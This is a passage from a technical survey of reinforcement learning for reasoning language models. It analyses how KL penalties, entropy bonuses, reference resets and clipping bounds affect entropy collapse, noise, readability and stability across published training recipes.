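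| Noisy: 0.500, 0.399, 0.101 | 0.945 | −0.095 | −0.026 |

Here the forward KL counteracts the collapse about three times as strongly as the reverse KL, but it counteracts the noise less than a third as strongly. So a GRPO penalty that visibly slows entropy collapse may still limit noise only weakly.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes long runs at NVIDIA that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. The runs used a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$) and no entropy bonus. They also used clip-higher, which raised the upper clipping bound to 0.4 and so allowed unlikely tokens to gain probability faster.

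In a separate comparison, entropy dropped sharply early in training with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. The penalty alone, clip-higher alone, and an adaptive entropy bonus inspired by He and colleagues each reduced the drop to some degree. Raising the sampling temperature only delayed the collapse. The NVIDIA researchers chose the penalty and clip-higher because the adaptive bonus added another sensitive setting.

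A coefficient as small as $\beta = 0.0001$ can still matter when several continuations earn the same reward. The reward doesn't favor any of them, but chance differences between batches can narrow the policy, and a weak but constant pull toward the reference model may be enough to offset that. The penalty can't keep wrong answers from becoming very unlikely, because at the optimum under the reverse KL with this coefficient, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by $e^{10{,}000}$.

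Later in training, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, and updates became less effective. *Scaling Up RL* doesn't trace this to particular tokens, but its formula for the KL term, $k_3$, suggests one way it could happen. For a sampled token with a probability of $10^{-5}$ under the policy and 0.1 under the reference model, $k_3$ is about 9,990. Multiplied by 0.0001, that is 1.0, about the size of a typical GRPO advantage. Each batch had 4,096 responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, so even tokens that rare would sometimes turn up. (The $k_2$ loss in ProRL, a closely related NVIDIA recipe, doesn't grow this way.)

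As expected from the earlier calculations, the penalty also didn't prevent repetition. In the third of eight training stages, response length suddenly increased, mainly because the model kept repeating its answers and didn't stop. The researchers fixed this by changing the reward to penalize responses that didn't end properly.

*ReToolSQL* tests larger coefficients, also without an entropy bonus. With $\beta = 0$, entropy collapsed to 0.10 within 40 steps. Another run used $\beta = 0.005$ for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and 0 after that. Its entropy fell only to 0.20, the model kept learning past step 100, and its final accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher than that of the run with $\beta = 0$. The paper links this result to work by Cui and others (2025), who identified policy entropy as central to sustained improvement in reasoning models.

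This is good evidence that an early penalty helped that model, the smaller of the two in the study. It doesn't show that the schedule was necessary, because the comparison has no run with a constant positive $\beta$. In the 31-billion-parameter model, entropy fell from 0.17 to between 0.02 and 0.08 during training, though the schedule still gave the best results.

### What a reference reset does to the limit

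When training stalled or validation scores dropped, the NVIDIA researchers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer. This brought the divergence back to zero and let learning continue. But the KL penalty no longer discourages changes already present in that copy, including any unwanted ones.

In the three-token example, suppose the policy has already moved to probabilities of 0.500, 0.399 and 0.101. Moving another 0.1 from "blue" to "qx" adds 0.529 nats to the divergence from the original reference model. If the reference is first reset to the current policy, the same move adds 0.049 nats, less than a tenth as much.

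Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the effect of repeated resets when every round of training reaches its optimum. Without an entropy bonus, each round multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them. After $k$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta/k}\Big),$$

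which is also the optimum of a single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$.

Their formula doesn't include an entropy bonus, but the same steps work with one. Each round then also raises the previous reference probabilities to the power $\gamma = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If all tokens have the same expected reward, the policy after $k$ rounds is the original reference model at temperature $(1+\alpha/\beta)^k$. With rewards included, the result is the same as one round with an unchanged $\alpha$ and the weaker penalty

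$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha}{(1+\alpha/\beta)^k - 1}.$$

For a very small $\alpha$ this is close to $\beta/k$. With more rounds it shrinks toward zero, and the optimum approaches that of a run with no penalty at all. For the ten-token example with $\alpha = \beta/9$ and equal rewards, the noise share grows quickly:

| Rounds | Temperature | Equivalent penalty | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | $\beta$ | 3.9% |
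| 2 | 1.23 | $0.47\beta$ | 12.2% |
| 3 | 1.37 | $0.30\beta$ | 29.9% |
| 4 | 1.52 | $0.21\beta$ | 53.8% |
| 5 | 1.69 | $0.16\beta$ | 74.2% |

A bonus that is safe with a fixed reference model may therefore be unsafe after a few resets. In practice, rounds usually end before the policy reaches the optimum, so the growth should be slower. The NVIDIA runs had no bonus, so this compounding doesn't apply to them.

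Ackermann and colleagues also found that runs with the same theoretical optimum can give different results. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts using a learned reward model, and treated a second reward model's scores as the true reward. A run with $\beta = 0.3$ and a reference reset every 200 steps reached about the same training reward after 1,200 steps as a run with $\beta = 0.06$ and no resets, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward. Keeping the original reference model and lowering the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ helped, but less than the resets did.

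Their explanation is that continuing to train after the reward levels off moves the policy to flatter regions of the objective, where the reward model is more accurate. Resets also keep the policy close to the good region found in the previous round. The advantage was less consistent on a general instruction-following task, where resets beat an ordinary KL penalty at one of three model sizes. These experiments concern errors in learned reward models, so they provide little evidence about junk tokens. The derivation also assumes the reverse KL, while the runs used the standard KL loss in TRL. Tang and Munos list TRL among the libraries that may use the wrong gradient.

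### The missing grid

Very few published runs vary $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together. The ablation by Wang and colleagues comes closest, but it uses only one positive value of $\beta$ and changes weight decay at the same time. The table lists the nominal coefficients of the runs in this section:

| Run | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha/\beta$ | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, default | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | $k_3$ in the loss |
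| Wang and colleagues, larger bonus | 0.003 | 0.001 | 3 | $k_3$ in the loss |
| Brantley and colleagues, PPO | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | $k_1$ in the reward |
| Brantley and colleagues, GRPO | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | $k_3$ in the loss |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | $k_3$ in the loss |
| *ReToolSQL*, schedule | 0 | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 | 0 while $\beta > 0$ | in the loss |
| Ackermann and colleagues, no resets | 0 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0 | in the loss |
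| Ackermann and colleagues, resets | 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | in the loss |

None of these runs has a nominal ratio between 0 and 1, the range in which the noise share in the ten-token example rises from 1% to 91% under the reverse KL. The calculations about the limit are therefore largely untested in the range where they matter most.

A useful grid would cover ratios of 0, 1/9, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 at two values of $\beta$, with a fixed reference model and the same averaging for both terms. Repeating each ratio at a different $\beta$ would test whether the ratio alone sets the noise level where the reward is neutral. Each combination would run once with $k_2$ and once with $k_3$ as the loss, because their predicted noise shares differ widely. Runs with the same bonuses but no penalty would serve as controls, for a total of just under thirty runs per dataset and random seed. The experiment would need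 at least two datasets, because the effect of a bonus depends heavily on the data.

Entropy and accuracy wouldn't be enough to judge the results. The logs should also include the number of sampled tokens to which the reference model assigns very low probability, say below one in a million, and the number of different correct solutions per prompt. Someone would still have to read samples, because the reference model may assign higher probability to junk once the text is garbled. Prompts that the policy always or never solves need separate figures, since the two terms act there without any reward gradient. The scores should come from the final checkpoint as well as the best one, which may predate the collapse.

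## Why did recipes for verifiable rewards drop the penalty?

In March 2025, three projects published recipes that train reasoning models without a KL penalty. Between them, they argued that training for long reasoning has to move the model far from where it started, that a program that checks answers is harder to fool than a learned reward model, and that the reference model uses memory and computation. Two more teams dropped the penalty later that year after finding that it held back training. None of the five reports tests whether the penalty keeps out noise. Four of the five final recipes also have no entropy bonus, which would be the main push toward noise for the penalty to counteract.

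### Long reasoning moves far from the starting model

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned, on competition mathematics without a KL term. Training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behavior while keeping it close to its starting point. They argue that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can end up far from that point, so they see no need for the restriction.

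Response length makes this argument stronger than it may look. The total divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens, while a right answer earns 1 however long it is. If the code averages the reward and KL terms over tokens in the same way, the penalty cancels the reward for a right answer once the total divergence reaches $1/\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Total divergence (nats) | Per token, 500-token response | Per token, 8,000-token response |
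|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 20 | 1.25 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which at least doubles these thresholds when rewards are 0 or 1. Even so, DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04 allows very little divergence from the reference model in a response of 8,000 tokens, while the 0.0001 used in NVIDIA's long runs allows plenty. The argument therefore rules out 0.04 for long responses, but it doesn't require a coefficient of zero.

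How far a model needs to move from the reference model also depends on what the reference model can already do. Yu and colleagues saw almost no checking or backtracking early in training, but clear examples of both later. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found self-reflection in nearly all the pretrained models they examined, including the base model for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

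Suppose the reference model has a 1% probability of starting a check at some position, and the policy raises this to 50%. The divergence at that position is 1.61 nats. Twenty such positions add up to 32 nats, which exceeds the threshold for $\beta = 0.04$ but is only about 3% of the threshold for $\beta = 0.001$.

### A verifier has no training distribution

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that removes the division by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. They also set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0 throughout. They reasoned that the KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary with a rule-based verifier because it checks answers the same way wherever the policy has moved.

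That removes one reason for the penalty but leaves others. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep text coherent, and a program that checks the final answer doesn't measure coherence. Liu, Chen and colleagues introduce the KL-penalized objective as "entropy-regularized", but they don't mention entropy when they argue for dropping the penalty.

A verifier's score can also rise without any improvement in the reasoning it is mainly meant to reward. When He and colleagues began training their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off about 40% of its responses, which then counted as wrong. Training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps mainly because fewer responses hit the limit, while the accuracy of the complete responses fell sharply. The shorter responses were still useful, since the model kept its accuracy at longer limits while using fewer tokens.

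### Memory, computation and tuning

A positive $\beta$, however small, requires a reference model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a second copy of the weights takes 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. By a common estimate, running text through a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six. The reference model therefore adds roughly a third to the computation for updates, but less to the total, because generating responses also takes a lot of computation.

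Mistral's *Magistral* argues that the penalty doesn't justify the compute it takes, because under GRPO the policy diverges substantially from the reference model even with it. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that dropping the KL term also leaves fewer settings to tune and simplifies the code.

*Magistral* gives a second reason in a later section, where the researchers write that the penalty mainly hindered training, since they expected the policy to move far from the original model. This seems to conflict with the first reason, because a penalty too weak to stop the policy from diverging shouldn't hinder it much. Both statements could be true at different coefficients.

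### Tests of the penalty

Yu and colleagues published no test of the KL penalty in *DAPO*. They raised the score on the 2024 AIME competition from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% by adding five changes one at a time, but removing the penalty wasn't one of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues also published no test, but they cite Hu and colleagues to suggest that removing the penalty might improve performance. *Magistral* cites *DAPO* as having found that the penalty hinders training, although *DAPO* contains no such comparison.

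Strong results probably helped popularize dropping the penalty. DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME 2024 by training Qwen2.5-32B. Starting from the same model, DAPO reached 50% with half as many steps, and Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1% with a tenth as many. Both projects used their own data, and Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO instead of GRPO, so comparing their results with DeepSeek's doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

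Hu and colleagues tested the penalty directly by training Qwen2.5-7B with the KL term in the loss, in the reward, or in neither. Without the KL term, training was most stable, the model had the best average score on two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, and its responses grew the longest. Both forms of the penalty slowed training. Training a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model also worked best without a KL loss.

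The most detailed test comes from He and colleagues. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had already learned long reasoning through fine-tuning, and used it as the reference model. In the first stage, they trained with $\beta = 0.001$ and $k_3$ as a loss. From the resulting checkpoint they started two second-stage runs, one with $\beta = 0.001$ and one with $\beta = 0$. Both runs had these settings:

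- 256 prompts per batch, with 16 responses to each
- two updates per batch
- a limit of 16,000 tokens per response
- a target of 0.2 nats for token entropy, maintained by an adaptive bonus

With the penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference model fell rapidly toward zero. Once the two models were very similar, the AIME 2024 score stopped improving significantly. He et al. concluded that the penalty holds back later stages of training, and they set $\beta = 0$ for every training stage of their released models.

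The same coefficient let the policy move away in the first stage but pulled it back in the second, which is odd. The report doesn't explain why, but response length may have contributed. He and colleagues raise the length limit from stage to stage, and longer responses accumulate more divergence. At 8,000 tokens and $\beta = 0.001$, the threshold in the table above is 0.125 nats per token. The models that Brantley and colleagues trained ended 0.09 to 0.17 nats from their base models, so the penalty can be about as large as the reward for a right answer.

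When used as a loss, $k_3$ gives very large weights to tokens the policy has made rare. This may also have contributed, if the first stage produced many such tokens.

Another possible cause is the formula for the KL loss. As written, it sums over every prompt in the batch, while the reward term leaves out prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. If half the prompts were left out, the penalty's relative weight would double. The sum over every prompt may only be a mistake in the notation.

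The experiment is therefore good evidence against using this KL term at this strength with a reference model from before the first stage. It does not show whether a smaller coefficient or the correct reverse-KL gradient would have avoided the problem. Using the first-stage checkpoint as the reference would at least have removed the pull back toward the original model.

### Magistral's moving-average reference

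Of the five teams, only Mistral's discusses the penalty as a way to control entropy. Its researchers describe the penalty as an alternative to the entropy bonus, which they had found unstable, and don't report a run that combined the two. So they don't say whether a penalty would have stopped entropy from rising too far on their mixed dataset.

They also tried a reference model that follows the policy. After each update, the reference model's weights become a weighted average of their previous values and the policy's current weights. Because this average trails the policy, the policy can move far over a long run, but sudden changes are still penalized. In the end, they found it simpler to adjust the upper clipping bound by hand.

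A moving-average reference, which in effect resets a little at every step, limits noise less than a fixed one. Suppose that the log-probability of a junk token rises by 0.01 per update and the reference trails the policy by about 100 updates. The log ratio between policy and reference then stays near 1 however long training lasts, whereas with a fixed reference it would reach 10 after 1,000 updates. A moving average can therefore resist a sudden entropy explosion, but it adapts to noise that builds up slowly.

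### Why these tests say little about noise

| Report | Starting model | Test of the penalty | Entropy bonus in final recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | pretrained | none | none |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | pretrained | none | none |
| Hu and colleagues | pretrained | loss, reward or neither | none |
| He and colleagues | fine-tuned | 0.001 or 0 in second stage | adaptive |
| *Magistral* | instruction-tuned | described without scores | none |

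The tests judged the penalty mainly by benchmark accuracy and training stability. Accuracy would reveal a full entropy explosion, since a model that writes only gibberish gets no answers right, but it wouldn't reveal junk text around a correct solution. The tests also didn't count sampled tokens that are very unlikely under the reference model.

The test by Hu and colleagues also had little noise to guard against. They state that their training used no entropy bonus, and they updated the policy only once per batch, which He and colleagues found to slow entropy collapse. Under those conditions, the penalty mostly restrained changes that the reward favored, so it makes sense that removing it helped.

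The test by He and colleagues includes an entropy bonus. Its coefficient starts at zero, rises by a fixed amount whenever entropy is below the target of 0.2, and falls by the same amount when entropy is above it. The bonus also switches off whenever entropy is above the target. That switch, not the KL penalty, stops the bonus from driving entropy far past 0.2.

The penalty would have been too weak to limit noise anyway. For one of their released models, He and colleagues changed the bonus coefficient in steps of 0.005. If the test used the same step size, one step from zero would have made that coefficient five times the KL coefficient. At that ratio, the noise share in the ten-token example is about 97% at the optimum under the forward KL. So the run with a penalty couldn't have shown much about one strong enough to limit noise.

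Leaving out the entropy bonus removes the only term that rewards noise directly, though other sources of noise remain. Yu and colleagues often saw gibberish and repeated words in very long responses, and linked them to an unhealthy rise in entropy. The case for dropping the KL penalty is therefore strongest for recipes that also drop the bonus. Adding a fixed bonus to one of these recipes recreates the conditions under which Jiang and colleagues and He and colleagues saw entropy explode.

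### Does the starting model explain the disagreement?

*Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models that haven't gone through supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's researchers started instead from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and found that a small penalty helped keep training stable and entropy up.

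A fine-tuned reference model already gives high probability to long, orderly reasoning, so the penalty for writing it is small. A pretrained reference model may give such text a low probability, so the penalty would work against the behavior that the reward reinforces.

But the published recipes don't all fit this pattern. NVIDIA's researchers cite He et al. among those arguing for removing the penalty, yet He et al. started from a larger model in the same distilled series. Hu et al. saw the same result with a fine-tuned Llama model as with a pretrained Qwen model. The *Magistral* models had also gone through instruction tuning before reinforcement learning, and the smaller one had trained on reasoning examples as well.

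The coefficient and the reference model are a better explanation. NVIDIA's researchers used $\beta = 0.0001$, a tenth of the value He and colleagues tested. When the KL term became too strong later in training, NVIDIA's team reset the reference model, while He and colleagues removed the penalty, and neither team tested the other's solution. Their measurements don't contradict each other either, because NVIDIA compared entropy at $\beta = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0$, while He and colleagues compared accuracy.

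### Current practice

Recipes for mathematics and code now commonly omit the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long responses, follows DAPO in removing it and adopts two of DAPO's other changes. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, both on Lambert's list, also omit it. Some papers now even use "GRPO" to mean a version without the penalty. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026), for example, presents the GRPO loss without a KL term, although DeepSeekMath's original objective had one.

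*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, calls removing the KL penalty common practice and reports no over-optimization or instability from it. This case goes beyond the original arguments for removal. The models had gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning, and the roughly 100,000 training prompts covered general chat and instruction following as well as mathematics and code. A language model judged some of the responses, and the argument that programmatic checks are hard to exploit doesn't cover those judgments.

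The results of *Olmo 3* support the claim that dropping the penalty did no damage. Scores rose on 13 of 17 benchmarks, including those for chat and safety, between the preference-trained checkpoint and the final 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The developers trained the 32-billion-parameter model for 750 steps and later extended the run to 2,300 steps for its successor, Olmo 3.1. They stopped because of limited computing resources, and performance hadn't fully leveled off. This is better evidence of stability over a long run than the 2025 ablations.

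*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty in its objective but varies its strength by domain, with a weak penalty or none in areas such as mathematics. One reinforcement learning stage combines reasoning and tool-use tasks, which receive rule-based rewards, with general requests, which a model grades against a rubric for each prompt. Varying the penalty makes sense with this mixture because a learned grader brings back the problem that Liu, Chen and colleagues said verifiers avoid. However, the paper reports varying the penalty to improve performance, not to address noise.

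A library's settings don't reliably show what developers use. Lambert says that Open Instruct applies a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05, but *Olmo 3* used the same library for reinforcement learning without a KL loss. If a paper names only its library or says only that it used GRPO, readers can't be sure what value of $\beta$ it used.

The penalty is also still used when staying close to the original model is part of the goal. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) studies reinforcement unlearning, which trains a model to stop using particular knowledge while otherwise behaving as before. Its rewards are verifiable, but its objective includes a KL penalty, estimated with $k_3$, to limit how much the model changes.

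## What is lost when the penalty is dropped?

Dropping the KL penalty removes the term that discourages changes with no effect on the reward. The best-supported loss is stability when training reuses old samples, because training got worse in two studies when researchers removed a KL term. Entropy has also grown out of control in recipes with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, but the researchers didn't test whether restoring the penalty would help. There is even weaker evidence that dropping the penalty leads to unreadable reasoning, forgotten skills, or errors that the verifier accepts.

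### Entropy can run away without a bonus

The entropy explosions described so far mostly came from recipes with an entropy bonus. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) report one without a bonus in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text as input, on about 39,000 reasoning problems. Their baseline followed the DAPO recipe, with an upper clipping bound of 0.28, three updates per batch and no KL penalty. Its entropy soon rose out of control and its training accuracy collapsed.

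A sample from the collapsed model starts as an ordinary argument about congruent triangles. It strays within a sentence, then turns into fragments of English, Chinese, Russian and French mixed with formatting code. This looks like the chain reaction Jiang and colleagues suggested, in which one odd token makes another more likely.

Huang and colleagues stopped the collapse with an entropy penalty, which is an entropy bonus with a negative coefficient. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 49.0% without the penalty, 52.7% with a coefficient of 0.02, 54.3% with 0.04, and 55.0% with 0.06 or 0.08, compared with 38.3% before training. The 49.0% must come from a checkpoint that still wrote sensibly on many problems, because a model that wrote only gibberish couldn't score that high.

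Their explanation is that a nonsensical response sometimes reaches the right answer by chance, and the reward then reinforces every token in it. Pure nonsense would rarely do so on problems with numerical answers. It is more plausible that a mostly sound response contains a few stray tokens but still reaches the right answer, so the stray tokens receive the response's full advantage.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, work out when such an update raises entropy. For a sampled token $a$ with advantage $\hat A$, a small step changes the entropy at that position by an amount proportional to

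$$-\hat A\,\pi(a)\,\big(1-\pi(a)\big)\,\big(\log\pi(a)+H\big).$$

The last factor changes sign at $\pi(a) = e^{-H}$, the same threshold that decides which logits an entropy bonus raises. This gives four cases:

| Sampled token | In a right response | In a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than $e^{-H}$ | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Less likely than $e^{-H}$ | entropy rises | entropy falls |

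The formula treats each token's logit as a separate parameter, which isn't true of a neural network. Even so, its estimates had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72 with the measured changes in three models.

Two of the four cases can spread noise without any bonus. The first is an unlikely token in a right response, where the token may be a useful new idea or junk. The second is a likely token in a wrong response. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.9, sensible alternatives share 0.0999, and junk has 0.0001. If an update lowers only the leading token's logit, until its probability is 0.8, the probability of every other token doubles, so the alternatives rise to 0.1998 and the junk to 0.0002.

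In the first ten steps of a GRPO run, Hao and colleagues found that clipping mostly affected unlikely tokens, whose probability ratios change fastest. The upper bound limits updates to these tokens in correct responses, which raise entropy, while the lower bound limits updates to them in incorrect responses, which lower it. Loosening the upper bound or tightening the lower one should therefore raise entropy.

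Their training runs agree. They removed both the KL term and the entropy term and made 16 updates per batch. With a large upper bound, entropy fell at first, then rebounded and kept growing. With a lower bound of 0.1, it grew throughout, whereas at 0.2 or more it fell quickly toward zero. Average accuracy on mathematics problems, in percent, changed little:

| Size of the bound | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
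|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound varied | 44.0 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 42.3 |
| Lower bound varied | 43.7 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 42.0 |

With an upper bound of 0.8, entropy grew late in training and the model scored 1.9 points lower than with the usual bound of 0.2. The real loss may have been larger, because the researchers tested the checkpoint that scored best on AIME 2024, and that checkpoint could predate much of the growth.

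A loose upper clipping bound doesn't prevent entropy collapse on its own. GRPO's entropy collapsed when Hao and colleagues set the bounds to 5 and 0.99, which nearly turns clipping off. Adding an entropy bonus to that setup made entropy rise rapidly, but average accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 44.9% without the bonus, so higher entropy doesn't always come with lower accuracy.

### When the reward carries no information

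A token that doesn't affect the answer gets a positive or negative advantage more or less at random. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which a coin flip decides the reward for every response. To first order, the random updates cancel and leave entropy unchanged, but a second-order effect remains.

With two possible tokens, one of probability $p$, its direction depends on

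$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Without clipping, entropy falls on average when $\Phi$ is positive and rises when it is negative. The sign changes when the likelier token has probability $p = 0.824$. For a 0.6 to 0.4 split, $\Phi$ is 0.92, so entropy falls. For 0.95 to 0.05, it is −1.65, so entropy rises. A rough intuition for the rise is that a lucky update can raise a rare token's probability much more than an unlucky one can lower it.

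Most positions in a language model's text have one very likely token, so this theory suggests that random rewards can raise entropy without an entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues found support for this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards with a KL coefficient of 0. Entropy rose without clipping and fell with a clipping bound of 0.2, even though clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

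Accuracy on MATH500 often improved in the unclipped runs even as entropy rose, so the rise wasn't necessarily harmful. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, however, the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. Clipping would normally limit such large updates, so step size explains this failure at least as much as noise does.

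None of these three studies included a KL penalty in the runs where entropy grew:

| Run | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | Entropy | What the study varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, DAPO baseline | none | none | rose out of control | entropy penalty |
| Hao and colleagues, large upper bound | none | none | fell, then grew | clipping |
| Hao and colleagues, lower bound of 0.1 | none | none | grew throughout | clipping |
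| Chen and colleagues, coin-flip rewards | none | none | rose without clipping | clipping |

In theory, the penalty should help. With no entropy bonus, the optimal policy at a position where the reward is neutral is the reference model, so a correctly computed penalty would pull against any drift toward noise. *Scaling Up RL* combined a small penalty with an upper clipping bound of 0.4, but its comparison of settings concerned the early fall in entropy, not a later rise. The evidence therefore shows only that the missing penalty coincided with the entropy growth. The tested causes are the clipping bounds, and Huang and colleagues tested an entropy penalty as a remedy.

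### Stability when rewards are rare

The clearest failure after removing a KL term comes from very small models. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained two-layer transformers from scratch to produce a transformed copy of a sequence of binary tokens. The models earned a reward only if the whole output was right. For each prompt they produced eight outputs, and GRPO passed over each batch four times. The table gives the percentage of outputs with any mistake:

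| Sequence length | GRPO, $\beta = 0.04$ | GRPO, $\beta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 |
| 9 | 30.0 | over 95 |
| 10 | 50.4 | over 95 |

This comparison tests the penalty directly because the two versions differ only in the KL term. But the term measures divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that produced the batch, because a model trained from scratch has no pretrained reference. The reference therefore resets with every batch, so the term slows the policy's movement within a batch but does not limit how far it moves over many batches.

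The experiment also can't show that the penalty limits noise, because its vocabulary has only two tokens. Entropy can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and there is no large set of junk tokens to spread probability over.

A KL term can stabilize training when most groups have no reward signal. A random output of length 8 has a 1 in 256 chance of being correct, so at the start about 97% of groups of eight contain no success and their advantages are all zero. The few successful groups move the policy, and on later passes over the batch the KL term in the other groups pulls it back toward $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

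Kaddour tested part of this by leaving out every group whose rewards were all equal, which also removed their KL terms. With sequences of length 8 and 32 outputs per prompt, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%, so including the groups without a reward signal evidently reduced the error.

In the same setup, GRPO reached an error of 4.3% with a single pass over each batch, lower than the 6.3% with four passes. If a single pass means a single update, as Kaddour's description implies, the KL term had no effect in the single-pass run, because on the first update the policy still equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The term therefore seems to matter because training reuses the batch, not simply because rewards are rare.

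The KL penalty also doesn't guarantee stability when training reuses the batch. With the penalty in place, the error was 37.6% with two passes and 1.1% with sixteen. Kaddour's language-model experiments don't isolate the penalty's effect, because each comparison between GRPO and the new method used the same KL setting for both.

Two earlier results with real language models fit the same pattern. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, training on outdated samples was unstable without a penalty toward the reference model and stable with one. Hu and colleagues, who updated only once per batch, found training most stable with no penalty. Hao and colleagues, however, made 16 updates per batch with clipping but no penalty, and their standard GRPO run still learned. So some restraint is useful when samples are reused, but it doesn't have to be a KL penalty.

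A KL term can also cause a collapse, as it did in *A Comedy of Estimators* when $k_3$ was part of the reward. The risk is greatest when successes disappear, because the KL term then acts alone, and a badly designed one can do more harm than having no penalty.

Tests of whether removing the KL penalty causes instability gave opposite results in different setups. Removing it was harmful when training used reused or outdated samples. The best evidence for using a pretrained reference model is the asynchronous experiment in *A Comedy of Estimators*, because Kaddour's KL term doesn't tie the policy to one.

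### Readable reasoning

A right-or-wrong reward scores readable and unreadable reasoning the same if they reach the same answer. A KL penalty toward a model that writes readable text may discourage unreadable reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee readability, since unreadable text has appeared both with and without such a penalty.

Without a penalty, Huang and colleagues saw the multilingual gibberish described above, and Yu and colleagues saw gibberish in very long responses. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on a single problem, with a weak penalty and an equally large bonus, eventually wrote similar fragments. In a better-known case, DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, even though its objective included GRPO's KL penalty. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the later R1 model.

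The formula for the optimum explains how this can happen. Suppose the model is reasoning in English, and the reference model gives a switch to Chinese at some point a probability of 0.001. If switching has no effect on the chance of a right answer, the optimum under the penalty keeps it at 0.001. Now suppose that switching raises the chance of a right answer by one percentage point. With no entropy bonus, the odds of switching are multiplied by $\exp(0.01/\beta)$:

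| $\beta$ | Factor | Probability of switching at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.28 | 0.13% |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 95.7% |

The calculation uses the reward and divergence for whole responses. It also assumes that the switch to Chinese adds no divergence later in the response. This is realistic because the reference model will usually continue in Chinese once the text is in Chinese, so the penalty applies mainly to the switch itself.

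A coefficient of 0.001 protects readable language only from changes that don't help the score. If mixed-language or abbreviated text raises the score even slightly, the reward outweighs the penalty. Without a penalty, readable language also loses its protection from neutral changes, whose frequency then depends on chance, the initial model and side effects of other updates.

Dropping the penalty should matter for that second kind of change, but these cases don't isolate its effect. Two of the four kept the penalty, and in the other two its absence only coincided with illegible text. In Huang and colleagues' baseline, entropy exploded across the whole model, which tells us little about a model that reasons well in an odd mixture of languages. R1-Zero shows that the penalty isn't sufficient, though it may still help. A fair test would be to train the same model with several values of $\beta$,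 count language switches and tokens that are very unlikely under the reference model, and ask people to read the correct solutions.

### Skills outside the training task

A model trained without a penalty may also drift until it loses skills that the training doesn't reward. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) suggests that this drift is smaller than one might fear. It compared reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning and found that, at similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less. How much a model forgot depended largely on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

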